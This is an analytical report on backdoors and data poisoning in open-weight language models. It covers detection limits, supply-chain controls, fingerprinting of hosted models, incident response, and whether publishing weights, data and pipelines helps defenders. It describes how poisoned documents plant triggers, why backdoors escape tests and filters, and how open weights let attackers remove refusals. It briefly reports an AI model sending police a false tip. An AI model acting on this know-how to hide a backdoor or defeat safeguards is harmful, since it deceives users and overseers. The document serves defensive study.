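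Tan and colleagues don't specify exactly which findings should lead to quarantine and which to a block, so each organisation would have to write those rules. The hospital's file would probably pass the format check and then go into quarantine because it has no signature or conversion record. If the third party that compressed the file then signed it, the hospital might release it from quarantine with a backdoor still inside. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that static scans can't fully detect subtle backdoors.

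Quarantine also takes up staff time. Few publishers use Hugging Face's signing option, so a gate that required those signatures would hold nearly everything from the hub. Staff might then get used to approving models without properly checking them.

The paper contains no measurements. The researchers plan to test the gate against a compromised software package modelled on a real attack on PyTorch, malicious files that other researchers collected from Hugging Face, and models with backdoors. Their main measure is:

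coverage = attack steps at which at least one rule fires / all attack steps

A gate that quarantined every file would score 100% on coverage, so the researchers also plan to count false alarms on clean models, record how often staff make exceptions, and time the checks. Those results will matter at least as much as the coverage score.

Some platforms already screen models for their customers. A post co-written by Hiep Dang of the security company HiddenLayer describes how Microsoft's Azure AI service uses HiddenLayer's scanner to check outside models before adding them to its curated catalogue. The scanner looks for malware, vulnerabilities and other signs of tampering, and customers can see the results on each model's card. Customers don't each have to run the same scan, but they all depend on one scanner.

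### What Microsoft and NVIDIA advise

On 16 October 2026 Microsoft announced a joint paper with NVIDIA on managing the risks of open-weight models. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) presents the paper as a guide for companies, with a shared taxonomy, evaluations and controls. The taxonomy has 30 types of risk in five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias.

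A company that runs such a model itself may have to add protections that a provider would otherwise supply. Help Net Security reports that, to deal with tampering, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior", which means checking the model's signature before testing it.

The order matters because a test result applies only to the file that was tested. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without affecting its performance on tasks. The hospital's file has undergone two of these changes, so the original developer's safety results may no longer apply to it.

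The advice to record an unsigned model's integrity as an open risk is milder than advice to quarantine the model, because staff can keep using it. The entry won't stop an attacker, but it can force someone to decide whether the hospital accepts the risk, and an investigator can later find out who decided and why.

Microsoft and NVIDIA also recommend that companies keep watching after deployment for new variants of the model, changes to the repositories that distribute it, new kinds of misuse and newly reported vulnerabilities. Because retraining may take too long when a new threat appears, companies need controls they can update quickly, such as input filters, output moderation, access restrictions, limits on the number of requests and human oversight.

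The two companies plan further papers on the systems and applications around a model. On 1 December NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, which it built with Microsoft and other partners. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*, Model Risk Bench combines the shared risk definitions with evaluations and with further training to reduce the weaknesses the evaluations find. The evaluations measure behaviour, so the hospital would still have to check separately which file it had.

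### Limiting and watching the running model

The hospital's model needs to read one patient's record and return a summary. Under the principle of least privilege, the hospital would give it access only to that record. Tan and colleagues recommend tight limits on network connections and file access for every model, including those that pass the gate.

These limits work even if nobody knows how the model was corrupted. The backdoored Qwen model that ProjectDiscovery ran in a coding agent could hand over credentials only because the agent had access to them. But the hospital can't take away the model's ability to write summaries. A backdoor that made it omit certain patients' allergies would need no network connection, and the best protection would be to have a doctor check the summary against the record.

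The hospital should log each prompt and answer with the model's hash and settings. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* explains that an AI system may give different answers to similar inputs, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. Logging any random seed as well would improve the chances of reproducing them. If someone later found a backdoor, the logged prompts could help investigators work out its trigger.

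An agent with access to the server might edit its own logs, which a model that only writes text can't do. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga recommends relying on logs from the systems that an agent contacts. He also wants companies to keep logs for longer, citing a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the police. The tip went undetected for 72 days, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would no longer have had any record of it to examine.

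Storing logs for longer creates a privacy problem, especially when the prompts are patient records. Participants in a May workshop at NIST raised the same conflict, according to MeriTalk. The hospital could encrypt the logs and restrict access to a few investigators, but it would still have another large store of medical data to protect.

NIST (2026) reports repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring AI systems after deployment.

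### Updates, rollback and retirement

The hospital should treat every update to the weights, the chat template or the program that runs the model as a new file, and repeat the approval checks. Automatic updates would let anyone who took over a publisher's account replace the approved version.

Refusing all updates isn't safe either. OWASP warns about unmaintained models and tells users to have a patching policy. People can read what changed in the program's source code, so the hospital could install urgent program fixes quickly and take longer to adopt new weights.

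Before each update, staff should save the complete working system, because old weights may behave differently with a new template or program. They should also practise restoring it. Restoring an old version can also restore its vulnerabilities, so the hospital should mark versions with known problems and prevent anyone from restoring them by mistake.

When the hospital retires the model, staff should cancel its access keys, remove it from every server and stop other programs from requesting it by name. They may want to keep one encrypted copy offline, with its hash and logs. If someone discovers a backdoor a year later, the hospital will need that copy to check whether the model's old summaries were affected.

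### A model behind a provider's service

The hospital could instead send its records to a provider that runs the model on its own computers. The hospital would then have no model file to hash, scan or load in isolation. Zingg and colleagues explain that customers of a closed model must trust that the provider serves the advertised model, trained it safely, added no malicious capability and won't change its behaviour in a later update.

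The provider of a hosted model can change the weights without telling anyone. It might switch to a smaller model to save money, or serve a backdoored model to one customer. Some services offer fixed versions, but customers still have to trust the provider about which weights are running. A downloaded model stays the same until its user changes it. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* presents this as an advantage for companies that have tested a model on hundreds of their own cases. But the provider of a hosted model can fix a fault for all its customers at once.

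Customers can look for a switch with behavioural fingerprinting. They send the service a fixed set of prompts, record how often it gives each answer, and repeat the test later. Suppose the original model answers "yes" to one prompt with probability p and its replacement does so with probability q. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the customer needs roughly this many calls in each round:

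n ≈ 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The customer needs about 385 calls per round to detect a fall in the share of "yes" answers from 60% to 50%, and about 38,000 to detect a fall from 60% to 59%. Using many different prompts can reduce the number of calls needed, and a switch to an unrelated model will probably change some answers a great deal.

If the replacement model behaves differently only when a trigger appears, then p = q for every ordinary prompt, and no number of calls with those prompts will reveal the change. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and send them to the original model. A mismatch doesn't prove that the model was replaced, because the provider may have changed only its hardware, filters or standing instructions.

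The customer also needs reference answers for comparison. If the provider claims to run a model with open weights, the customer can get them by running the genuine weights elsewhere. With a closed model, the customer has only earlier answers from the same service. Comparing against those may reveal a change, but it can't show that the service was running the advertised model to begin with.

### After someone finds tampering

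If a researcher announces that the medical fine-tune contains a backdoor, the hospital should first search its inventory for the model and anything made from it. It should then stop the model, cancel its access keys and save the evidence before anyone deletes the file or reinstalls the server.

In October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in "Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation". "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI and covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test AI agents, but some of the advice would also help the hospital.

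According to the National Law Review, the agencies want organisations to keep evidence including the weights, checkpoints, software environments and network logs, as well as records of actions that the agent attempted but the system refused. The logs should have timestamps and resist tampering. People should verify the key facts, and any model that helps with the analysis should come from a different family. For the hospital, using a different family would reduce the risk of investigating a backdoor with a model that has the same one.

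Organisations should also have policies for shutting a system down when its controls fail, or when its monitors stop working or show signs of tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Before restarting, they should rebuild the system from verified copies of the weights, code and settings, and check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

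The practices don't cover backdoors well, because they define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed, and they count the actions of an intentionally backdoored model as instructed. The Mitiga co-founder calls this a blind spot. A more practical problem is that the hospital may have no verified copy to rebuild from, because its oldest copy could contain the same backdoor.

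NIST plans further guidance that would cover incidents in the AI supply chain, and may update its advice on logs to include provenance and forensic evidence. MeriTalk reports that the plan has no deadlines. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) already includes a sample playbook for detecting poisoned training data.

Participants in the NIST workshop also wanted stronger contract terms on when suppliers must report incidents, but a hospital that downloaded a free file probably has no contract with any of the three developers.

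### Why a repair may fail

The hospital or the medical firm might try to remove the backdoor by training the model on clean examples. Each training step changes the weights W as follows:

W ← W − η∇L(W)

Here L measures the model's errors on the clean examples, ∇L shows how each weight affects those errors, and η sets the size of the change. If none of the examples contains the trigger, the backdoor causes no errors, so training tends to leave the weights behind it largely unchanged. Changes to other behaviour may weaken the backdoor by accident, as happened slowly with Pythia, but this is unreliable.

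If investigators know the trigger, they can train the model to respond to it normally, but variants of the trigger or a separate backdoor may still work. Zingg and colleagues say that neither safety fine-tuning nor unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge or behaviour, is a robust repair, and that developers would probably have to retrain the model. Retraining is expensive, and it helps only if developers first remove the poisoned data or whatever else caused the problem.

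An output filter may be a useful stopgap on the hospital's own server. The original developer can recommend the filter, but can't force people who run their own copies to use it.

### Why developers cannot recall published weights

A developer can delete a tampered model from a hub and publish a warning, but users keep the copies they have downloaded. The US telecommunications agency NTIA notes that developers who publish weights cannot withdraw access to them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes the same point about advanced models, and the UK AI Security Institute warns that harmful capabilities can spread irreversibly through open weights.

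A list of banned hashes would miss every fine-tuned or compressed version, and their publishers may not have recorded where the weights came from. The developer would have to find these versions one by one, without knowing how many people had downloaded them privately.

A developer can keep more control by never releasing readable weights. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a system from the company OPAQUE. The developer sends the customer encrypted weights. To get the decryption key before each launch, the customer's hardware must prove to a key service that it meets the developer's conditions. If the conditions change, the developer can withdraw access.

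This might let a developer stop a backdoored model from restarting on a customer's server, but it would also let the developer cut off a hospital that depended on the model. OPAQUE says it has run the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration uses synthetic evidence, so it tests the software's logic but not the hardware. An attacker who had extracted a signing key from an approved processor could still pass the service's signature check, obtain the weights and keep a copy that the developer couldn't withdraw.

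## The argument for transparency, premise by premise

The hospital's controls limit the harm a tampered model can do, but they don't show whether the model contains a backdoor. Many advocates of open models want developers to publish the weights, the training data, and the pipeline (the code and settings that turn data into weights). Outsiders could then check the model themselves.

### What supporters say

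Huynh and Hardouin of Mithril Security, who devised the Alice and Bob example, compare running a model of unknown origin to running an unknown program. If users knew for certain which code and data produced a model, they would only have to audit those. Huynh and Hardouin call open source necessary but not sufficient, because someone must also prove that the weights came from the published material. They add that such a proof can show who is accountable after someone discovers that a model has been poisoned. It gives no protection beforehand unless people keep reviewing the code and data, so Huynh and Hardouin want whole communities to review them.

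Others have argued for open data specifically. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, was preparing a definition of open-source AI. Its draft, RC1, did not require developers to publish their training data. In *Turning Open Source AI Insecurity up to 11 with RC1*, a post on the organisation's forum, a security professional called it grossly negligent to release the draft in that form, arguing that "Without the training datasets, it is impossible to detect and prevent all backdoor attacks." The post also likened open-weight models to freeware, programs that people once gave away without the source code.

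Someone replied with the example of a model that adds an advertisement to every answer. If an ordinary open-source program did this, a user could delete the offending lines and rebuild it, but a user with only a model's weights can't do the same. Nobody in the thread defended the draft. The original poster conceded that businesses can deploy open weights from Meta or Mistral, because those companies have reputations and regulators, and because so many people use their models that some flaws would come to light. The poster was worried about the many small, little-known developers.

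Developers of fully transparent models make similar claims. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes what it calls the whole "model flow" of Olmo 3, meaning every stage, checkpoint, dataset and dependency. In its 2025 announcement, Ai2 says the goal is to "engender greater trust" and make the model easier to adapt. In VentureBeat's *Ai2's Olmo 3 family challenges Qwen and Llama with efficient open reasoning*, an Ai2 representative went further, saying companies can trust that the model did not take in anything it shouldn't have. Xu and colleagues say readers can trace every claim in the Apertus 1.5 report to something the project has released.

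"Greater trust" is a modest aim, and publication could achieve it by making some kinds of lies harder to tell. The assurance in VentureBeat is much stronger. A company could rely on it only if someone had examined the data, would have recognised anything bad in it, and knew that Ai2 had used no other data.

### Models that qualify

Zingg and colleagues list 13 models or model families as fully transparent in October 2026. They are Olmo, Apertus 1.5, EleutherAI's Pythia, Hugging Face's SmolLM3, LLM360's K2, MAP-Neo, Stanford's Marin, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, BigCode's StarCoder2, Apple's OpenELM, France's Lucie-7B, Finland's Poro 34B and Japan's LLM-jp.

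Three of these have known gaps in their data. A small fraction of SmolLM3's data is not public, NVIDIA lacks the right to redistribute some of Nemotron 3's, and some of Poro's datasets are inaccessible or have lost their licence. Zingg and colleagues still count them, because their definition requires only a large percentage of the data, not all of it.

### The precedent from software

The argument draws much of its strength from open-source software. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the programmer Eric Raymond proposed that with enough independent reviewers, every bug is easy for someone to find. This is now called the many-eyes principle. Anyone can read the source code, and reproducible builds let them check that the program they run came from it.

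Two famous attacks show how far this works. In 2020 investigators found that intruders had broken into the build system of SolarWinds, an American company that sells network-management software. The intruders swapped in an altered source file during the build, so the code in the company's repository looked clean. SolarWinds signed the resulting program, and about 18,000 customers downloaded it. Because the source was closed, no customer could rebuild the program and notice the difference. Publishing the source would have helped only if someone had rebuilt the program, because reading the code would have revealed nothing wrong.

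The second attack was on xz, a free compression library used in most Linux systems. Someone calling themselves Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years, became a maintainer, and in early 2024 released two versions containing a backdoor. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz before most Linux distributions had put the new versions into their stable releases.

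Openness helped Freund find the cause and helped others confirm it quickly. It also helped the attacker, who could join the project only because it accepted strangers. Nobody found the backdoor by reading the source. The attacker had hidden the malicious code in test files that looked like meaningless data, and had put part of the script that activated it in the release package but not in the public repository. A model's weights are more like those test files than like readable code.

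Zingg and colleagues cite other reasons to doubt the many-eyes principle. The security researcher Ross Anderson challenged it on theoretical grounds in 2002. A 2011 comparison by Guido Schryen found no significant difference between open and closed software in the number or severity of vulnerabilities. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a widely used encryption library, went unnoticed for about two years even though the library's source code was public. Most such flaws are accidental, and a deliberately hidden backdoor should be harder to find.

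### Four differences between models and software

Even if openness makes software more secure, the same may not be true of language models. Zingg and colleagues identify four differences.

| Difference | Open-source software | Fully transparent language model |
|---|---|---|
| Limited reproducibility | Outsiders can often rebuild the program and compare it bit by bit | Retraining costs a great deal and will almost certainly give different weights |
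| Difficulty of patching | Most patches change a few lines, and users get them through app stores or automatic updates | Cheap repairs are unreliable, and there is no established way to send them to users |
| Impact of vulnerabilities | A flaw usually harms whoever runs the program, so they want the patch | Someone can use a jailbroken model to harm people who have never used it, and has no reason to patch it |
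| Low interpretability | Programmers try to keep code simple enough for others to review | Nobody can read a model's behaviour from its weights, and the data are too vast to inspect in depth |

Zingg and colleagues note that one of these differences, low interpretability, may also make it harder to plant a precise backdoor, because the attacker can't be sure in advance what the poison will do.

The case for transparency as a defence against tampering depends on six premises:

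1. Testing alone cannot clear a finished model.
2. Publication lets outsiders inspect what went into the model.
3. Inspectors would recognise tampering if they saw it.
4. The published data and code are what produced the weights.
5. People can remove tampering once they find it.
6. The risk of exposure deters people from tampering.

To catch tampering before anyone uses the model, outsiders need to inspect the data, recognise poisoned examples, and verify that this is the data used to train the model.

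### Testing alone cannot clear a finished model

This premise has strong support. None of the available detectors can rule out a backdoor, and cryptographers have proved that some backdoors in certain models would escape every efficient test.

One objection is that users may not need to detect a backdoor to be safe from it. In 2025 Shafi Goldwasser and three other researchers showed in theory that a wrapper, a program placed around a model, can remove some backdoors without anyone finding them. Zingg and colleagues say this works for open and closed models and somewhat reduces the need for detection. But the wrapper removes only some kinds of poisoning, so a model could still be poisoned after a user applied it.

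The critics of RC1 are right that nobody can detect every backdoor without the training data, but having the data doesn't make this possible either, so the premise proves less than they suggest. Because testing can't find every backdoor, users need some other kind of evidence. Whether published data can supply it depends on the other premises.

### Outsiders can inspect what went in

The best evidence for this comes from LAION-5B, an open dataset of images and captions used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. The academics Pal, Rai and Nag write in Business Today that the Stanford Internet Observatory identified over a thousand instances of child sexual abuse material in the dataset in December 2023. LAION released a version with safety fixes the following August. If the dataset had been private, outsiders could not have searched it.

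The objection is that developers rarely publish all their training data, and an attacker can exploit even a small gap. The poisoning experiments used only 250 documents, whereas a developer who withheld 0.01% of a billion documents would leave 100,000 unpublished. Some of the published text may also come from closed models, whose training data outsiders can't see. Zingg and colleagues cite research showing that developers often overstate how transparent their models are, and that even some supposedly fully transparent models have poor records of where their data came from.

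Developers can answer much of this by publishing more carefully. The Apertus team links to a public list of all its training datasets, with reproducible versions and licences. It has also released its fine-tuning mix, the pool of answers it scored for preference training, and the preference pairs it built from that pool. An outsider can therefore inspect far more of Apertus than of a model with only open weights, and can at least ask about any gap. The premise holds for the data that a developer publishes.

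### Inspectors would recognise tampering

Suppose a dataset has a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a team reads a million at random. These numbers are only an illustration. Each poisoned document has a one in a thousand chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the team reads at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

To raise this chance to 95%, the team would have to read about 12 million documents. Real datasets can be larger. According to Ai2's *Going beyond open data*, the training data for one of its earlier models, OLMo 2 32B Instruct, contain about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. If 250 of those documents were poisoned, a sample of a million would include at least one only about 7.5% of the time. The average document is about 1,400 tokens long, so one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 36 working years to read the sample.

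The readers must also recognise the poison. If they do so with probability r each time they see a poisoned document, and read a fraction f of the dataset, the chance of success becomes

P = 1 − (1 − f × r)²⁵⁰

| Share of poisoned documents recognised | One million read | 12 million read | All one billion read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22% | 95% | 100% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 0.25% | 3% | 92% |

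The last column contains the best argument for the premise. Software such as a language model could read a billion documents, which people can't, and according to the formula even a poor detector would probably catch something. At an assumed price of ten cents per million tokens, checking six trillion tokens would cost $600,000, which a government or a large company could afford.

The formula assumes that the detector has an independent chance of catching each poisoned document, but an attacker will probably write all 250 in a similar way, so a detector that misses one may miss them all. False alarms are also a serious problem. A detector that recognised 1% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean ones would produce about a million false alarms and two or three real finds, which someone would have to pick out by hand.

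Inspectors are more likely to find poisoned documents if they look for patterns, such as a rare phrase that keeps appearing next to strange text. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the poisoned documents followed the trigger with random tokens, which a reader would find odd, but a careful attacker would avoid anything so obvious. Zingg and colleagues cite research showing that poison can work even if the target behaviour never appears verbatim in the data, and that attackers can encrypt a hidden capability so that only the trigger unlocks it.

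It is also unclear whether anyone is checking for backdoors. The Apertus report compares its pre-release evaluations with two common lists of AI risks, but the comparison doesn't include backdoors. The report marks the risk from outside components as "evaluated" because the project uses only openly available components and documents its data and code. This openness makes inspection possible but doesn't show that anyone has done it.

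The team did test for one type of poisoned data: false stories that some propaganda campaigns spread partly so that language models will learn to repeat them. Xu and colleagues report that Apertus rarely repeated the publicly known examples the team tried. The team could run this test because it already knew the stories, just as the investigators of LAION-5B knew what kind of material they were looking for. With today's tools, the premise is reasonable for tampering that inspectors can describe in advance, but not for a well-hidden backdoor.

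### The published data and code produced the weights

A dishonest developer could publish a clean dataset and secretly train on 250 poisoned documents as well. Reviewers of the published dataset would miss the poisoning, just as SolarWinds customers would have missed the backdoor if they had inspected only the clean source code.

In a press release on Business Wire, Ai2 says its approach to openness makes progress "verifiable". Outsiders can verify a great deal about Olmo 3, but not yet that it was trained as Ai2 describes. Even an honest rerun of the training would probably not produce a matching model, and Donaghy and colleagues say that today's open-source models cannot be fully verified. Existing methods of proving how a model was trained either work only for small models and fine-tuning or cannot rule out the use of a little extra data.

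Defenders of transparency can reply that a false history is hard to maintain. A developer who also publishes intermediate checkpoints, logs and the model from every stage has to make all of them agree, and a disgruntled employee could reveal the truth at any time. This reply is good if the developer lied about a large part of the training. A developer who secretly trained on another company's private data for a month would have to invent a month of records. But an extra 250 documents would barely affect the logs, so the developer could publish the real checkpoints and omit only those documents.

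For current large models, users therefore have to take this premise on trust. If the developer is honest, the published data are probably the data used to train the model, though an insider could have trained it on other data without the developer's knowledge. If the developer might be malicious, the published data are weak evidence about the weights.

### People can remove tampering once they find it

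Ai2 has shown that open data can help correct a fault in a model. Its OLMo 2 13B model output August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its pretraining data ended in December 2022. The researchers used a tool called OLMoTrace and found examples containing the wrong date in the post-training data. They then removed statements about cutoff dates from the post-training data for the 32-billion-weight model.

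That correction went into the next model. An existing model would probably need retraining, because cheaper repairs are unreliable. Many users may also never hear of a repair, or may have fine-tuned their copies so much that the repair no longer fits. Pal, Rai and Nag report that after the discovery in LAION-5B, withdrawal of the affected models was recommended but could not be automated, because no software connected the dataset to the models built from it.

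Published checkpoints can reduce the computation needed for retraining. If the poison was in the preference data, anyone with enough processors could go back to the checkpoint from before preference training, delete the poisoned pairs and repeat the remaining stages. They could do this even if the original developer had gone out of business or refused to help, whereas only the developer could retrain a closed model this way.

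Checkpoints help much less if the poison was in the pretraining data. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through a training run, the first one appears, on average, after about 0.4% of the training, so going back to a clean checkpoint means repeating nearly the whole run.

Distribution is easier to improve. The Apertus team asks people to accept its usage policy before they download the model, and uses the same system to send updates to those who deploy it. The updates won't reach people who got a copy elsewhere. Users usually have a good reason to replace a backdoored model, since they are often the victims, but someone using a jailbroken model to plan a crime does not. Open data and checkpoints let more people make some repairs, but they don't make models as easy to patch as software.

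### The risk of exposure deters

A developer who plants a backdoor and publishes everything takes a risk of exposure that a closed developer avoids. The data will remain available for years while detection tools improve, so a backdoor planted in 2026 could be found with the methods of 2030. A company that depends on its reputation might decide that even a small chance of exposure is too much.

Zingg and colleagues are unconvinced. A software company has good reason not to publish a program that differs from its source code, because anyone can rebuild the program from that code and detect the difference. They argue that if nobody could make that comparison, the company would feel much less pressure, or none, to keep the two consistent. They also worry that transparency could give users a false sense of security.

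The disagreement is about the size of the risk. If q is the chance of exposure, L the attacker's loss if exposed and G the gain from tampering, a rational attacker holds back when

q × L > G

Exposure requires several things to go wrong for the attacker. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody examines the relevant data, a 10% chance that they recognise the poison, a 50% chance that they can connect it to the released weights, and a 20% chance that they can show the developer put it there. These figures are invented, but together they give

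q = 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5%

The loss would then have to be more than 200 times the gain. That might well be true of a large company, which has a valuable business to protect and could be sued or prosecuted. But an anonymous uploader can simply open a new account. Even the large company might escape blame by saying that the poison came from the web.

Deterrence therefore works best on developers whom users already have some reason to trust. The poster who criticised RC1 conceded much the same about Meta and Mistral. Deterrence probably works less well on the unknown developers who worried the poster most, and hardly at all on outsiders who poison web pages anonymously.

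### What openness still lets outsiders do

Outsiders can use transparency to run several narrow checks on a model, but not to clear it. These checks mostly depend on knowing what to look for.

The many-eyes principle applies fairly well to the pipeline, because most of it is ordinary code. Xu and colleagues list 14 code repositories for Apertus 1.5, covering data preparation, training and evaluation. Reviewers can look for a line that loads an undisclosed file, or for a program that picks training examples in a suspicious order. They can also find malicious code in the files that users run. Pal, Rai and Nag mention about a hundred models on Hugging Face that ran hidden code on any machine that loaded them.

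Open data also let investigators trace a problem after someone has noticed it. OLMoTrace searches the training data for long, unusual passages that also appear word for word in a model's answer. It normally takes a few seconds and shows up to ten documents for each passage. If a backdoored model always inserted the same malicious line of code, and that line had come from the poisoned documents, an investigator could use the tool to find them. The tool wouldn't help if the model wrote a new version of the flaw each time. Ai2 cautions that a match shows only where a model may have learned something.

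Investigators who know the trigger can also try it on earlier versions of the model. The Apertus team's separate checkpoints for each training stage make this possible. If the trigger has no effect on one version but works on the next, the tampering probably happened in between. Investigators then know which data and code to examine first, and sometimes which people to interview.

Open data are especially useful for checking benchmark scores. If a test's questions were in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers. Anyone can search an open dataset for the questions, because they know the exact text to look for. Users of a closed model can't, so they can't easily tell skill from memorisation. A dishonest developer could still leave the test questions out of the published data, or reword them.

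Outsiders can also repeat part of the training. This could reveal that a developer used a completely different dataset or method than it reported, but not that the data contained a small amount of poison. The computing needed depends on the stage. After releasing Olmo 3, Ai2 extended one reinforcement-learning run by 21 days on 224 graphics processors, or about 113,000 processor-hours. A university might more easily repeat a short fine-tuning stage.

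Finally, full publication lets the public check attested training against the code, data and weights, although users still have to trust the chip maker.

Zingg and colleagues conclude that open weights and data do not meaningfully help people detect poisoned models, and that the effect of an open pipeline is less clear. The table shows what each kind of publication can do against the four adversaries they describe.

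| Adversary | Open weights | Open data | Open pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile user | Researchers can study weaknesses, but so can the attacker | Little protection; may help the attacker choose a prompt | Reviewers can improve the safeguards, but the attacker can study them too |
| Outside poisoner | Users can compare hashes to spot an altered copy; scanners catch some backdoors | Investigators can trace poison once they know what to look for | Reviewers can suggest better filters, but the attacker can learn to evade them |
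| Malicious insider | Scanners catch some backdoors; earlier checkpoints may show when one appeared | Outsiders may find poison that the insider left in the published data | Reviewers may spot suspicious loading or ordering of data |
| Malicious developer | The developer can't secretly change a copy that the user runs | Weak evidence unless someone can prove that these data produced the weights | Weak evidence for the same reason, but the public can check attested training if the data and weights are also open |

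## What openness costs, and who should see what

Publishing a model gives outsiders ways to check it, but also helps attackers, exposes the developer to lawsuits and gives information to competitors. These risks differ for weights, data and pipeline, so a developer can decide on each separately.

### What attackers gain from open weights

The provider of a closed model can filter its answers, limit requests and ban accounts. With open weights, an attacker can run the model privately and remove its refusals with cheap fine-tuning. The attacker can also use the model's internals to calculate which changes to a prompt make a forbidden answer more likely. Zingg and colleagues cite research in which such attacks outperformed the best attacks that used only the model's answers. Some of these attacks also work on other models, including some unrelated ones, so releasing one model's weights can make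 closed models less safe too.

A model's initial training limits the abilities that fine-tuning can add. A developer can therefore estimate the worst case before release by fine-tuning its own model for dangerous tasks and testing the result.

Defenders also learn from access to open weights. Much of what researchers know about jailbreaks and how to resist them comes from experiments on open-weight models, and some of it applies to closed models too. Zingg and colleagues accept this but think attackers currently gain more, because models are hard to patch and attackers may have more reason than defenders to pay for the computing power needed to find a weakness. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and they call for research to quantify the added risk. Most of the harm comes from misuse rather than tampering, and much of it falls on people who gain nothing from open weights.

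Weights can also leak information about the training data. The memorisation test that helps an auditor check a training run also lets an attacker find out whether a model trained on a particular document. Such membership inference attacks are generally weak against large pretrained models, and having the weights makes them only slightly stronger. They work better on fine-tuned models, so someone with a copy of a patient's letter might be able to tell whether the medical firm had trained on it.

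### What open data exposes

Open data can show an attacker what a model's safety training barely covers. A model may be able to answer a harmful request in a less common language but fail to detect that the request is harmful. An attacker could look for a language that is fairly common in the pretraining data but rare in the safety examples. This only saves some effort, because the attacker could also try several languages and see which works. Defenders can run the same search and add safety examples in the neglected languages, which research suggests reduces the problem.

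For many developers, the legal risk of publishing training data probably matters more. Anyone can search a published dataset for their own book or home address. If they find it, the developer has effectively admitted to using the text, even though publication can't prove to a suspicious user that the weights came from that dataset.

Keeping training data private offers only limited protection against copyright claims. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic, whose models are closed, settled the copyright case Bartz v. Anthropic for $1.5 billion. Researchers have also extracted training text from closed models just by prompting them. Still, a copyright owner can start a case much more easily with a searchable dataset.

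Developers can use software to delete personal details before training, which protects the dataset and the model, but the software misses some details and removes some useful text. They can also use a training method that makes a model less likely to repeat passages word for word. Nobody yet knows whether courts will consider these measures sufficient. Users face some risk too, since they could lose access to the model because of a lawsuit, and a model that a government uses is likely to attract more scrutiny.

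Openness puts developers at a commercial disadvantage partly by limiting the data they can train on. High-quality private data improves models, but its owners rarely agree to publish it. A developer who promises to release everything may therefore end up with a weaker model. Some developers avoid this problem by publishing most of their data and keeping the rest private.

### What an open pipeline reveals

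When a data pipeline is open, poisoners can see how to word text so that it passes the filter, and Zingg and colleagues cite research indicating that this kind of evasion works. This especially worries them because filtering out dangerous material is one of the few safeguards that still works after the weights are public. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals much more easily than it can supply knowledge the model never had.

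Hiding the filter helps less if the dataset is published, because an attacker could compare it with a public web crawl and work out roughly what the filter keeps. To protect the filter properly, the developer would have to withhold much of the dataset as well.

Some pipelines also include guardrails, separate programs that screen prompts and answers. There is some evidence that attackers with access to a model's guardrails get past them more often.

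Reviewers can also use the code to suggest better filters. Replacing a filter costs less than retraining a model, but the new filter protects only later models.

### How much developers disclose now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT published its third and latest edition in December 2025. The 13 companies it covered averaged about 41 points, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, and according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, neither shares any information about its training data.

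The fall in the average score since 2024 partly reflects changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says the researchers replaced many indicators and made others harder to meet, and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) advises interpreting the drop with care for that reason. The researchers also scored four companies for the first time. Those four averaged 21.5, while the nine that returned from 2024 averaged about 49.

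Some of the decline is still real. Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to disclose. AI21 Labs, for example, gave figures for its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Seven of the nine returning companies scored lower, with Meta down 29 points and Mistral down 37. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

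Developers that publish their models' weights often, but not always, disclose more about other things too. The five open-weight developers scored higher for transparency on average than the eight closed ones, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are among the most influential open ones, averaged only 30. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were the most transparent, particularly about data and computing. This suggests that disclosure can help a company win customers, although these customers may be content with a good description of the data.

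Training data has been one of the weakest areas in every edition. Two of the current indicators would matter to someone investigating tampering: whether a third party has direct access to the data, and whether the company describes the data well enough for outsiders to recreate it. But none of the 100 indicators covers signed model files or proof that the stated data produced the weights, so a dishonest developer with good documentation could score very well.

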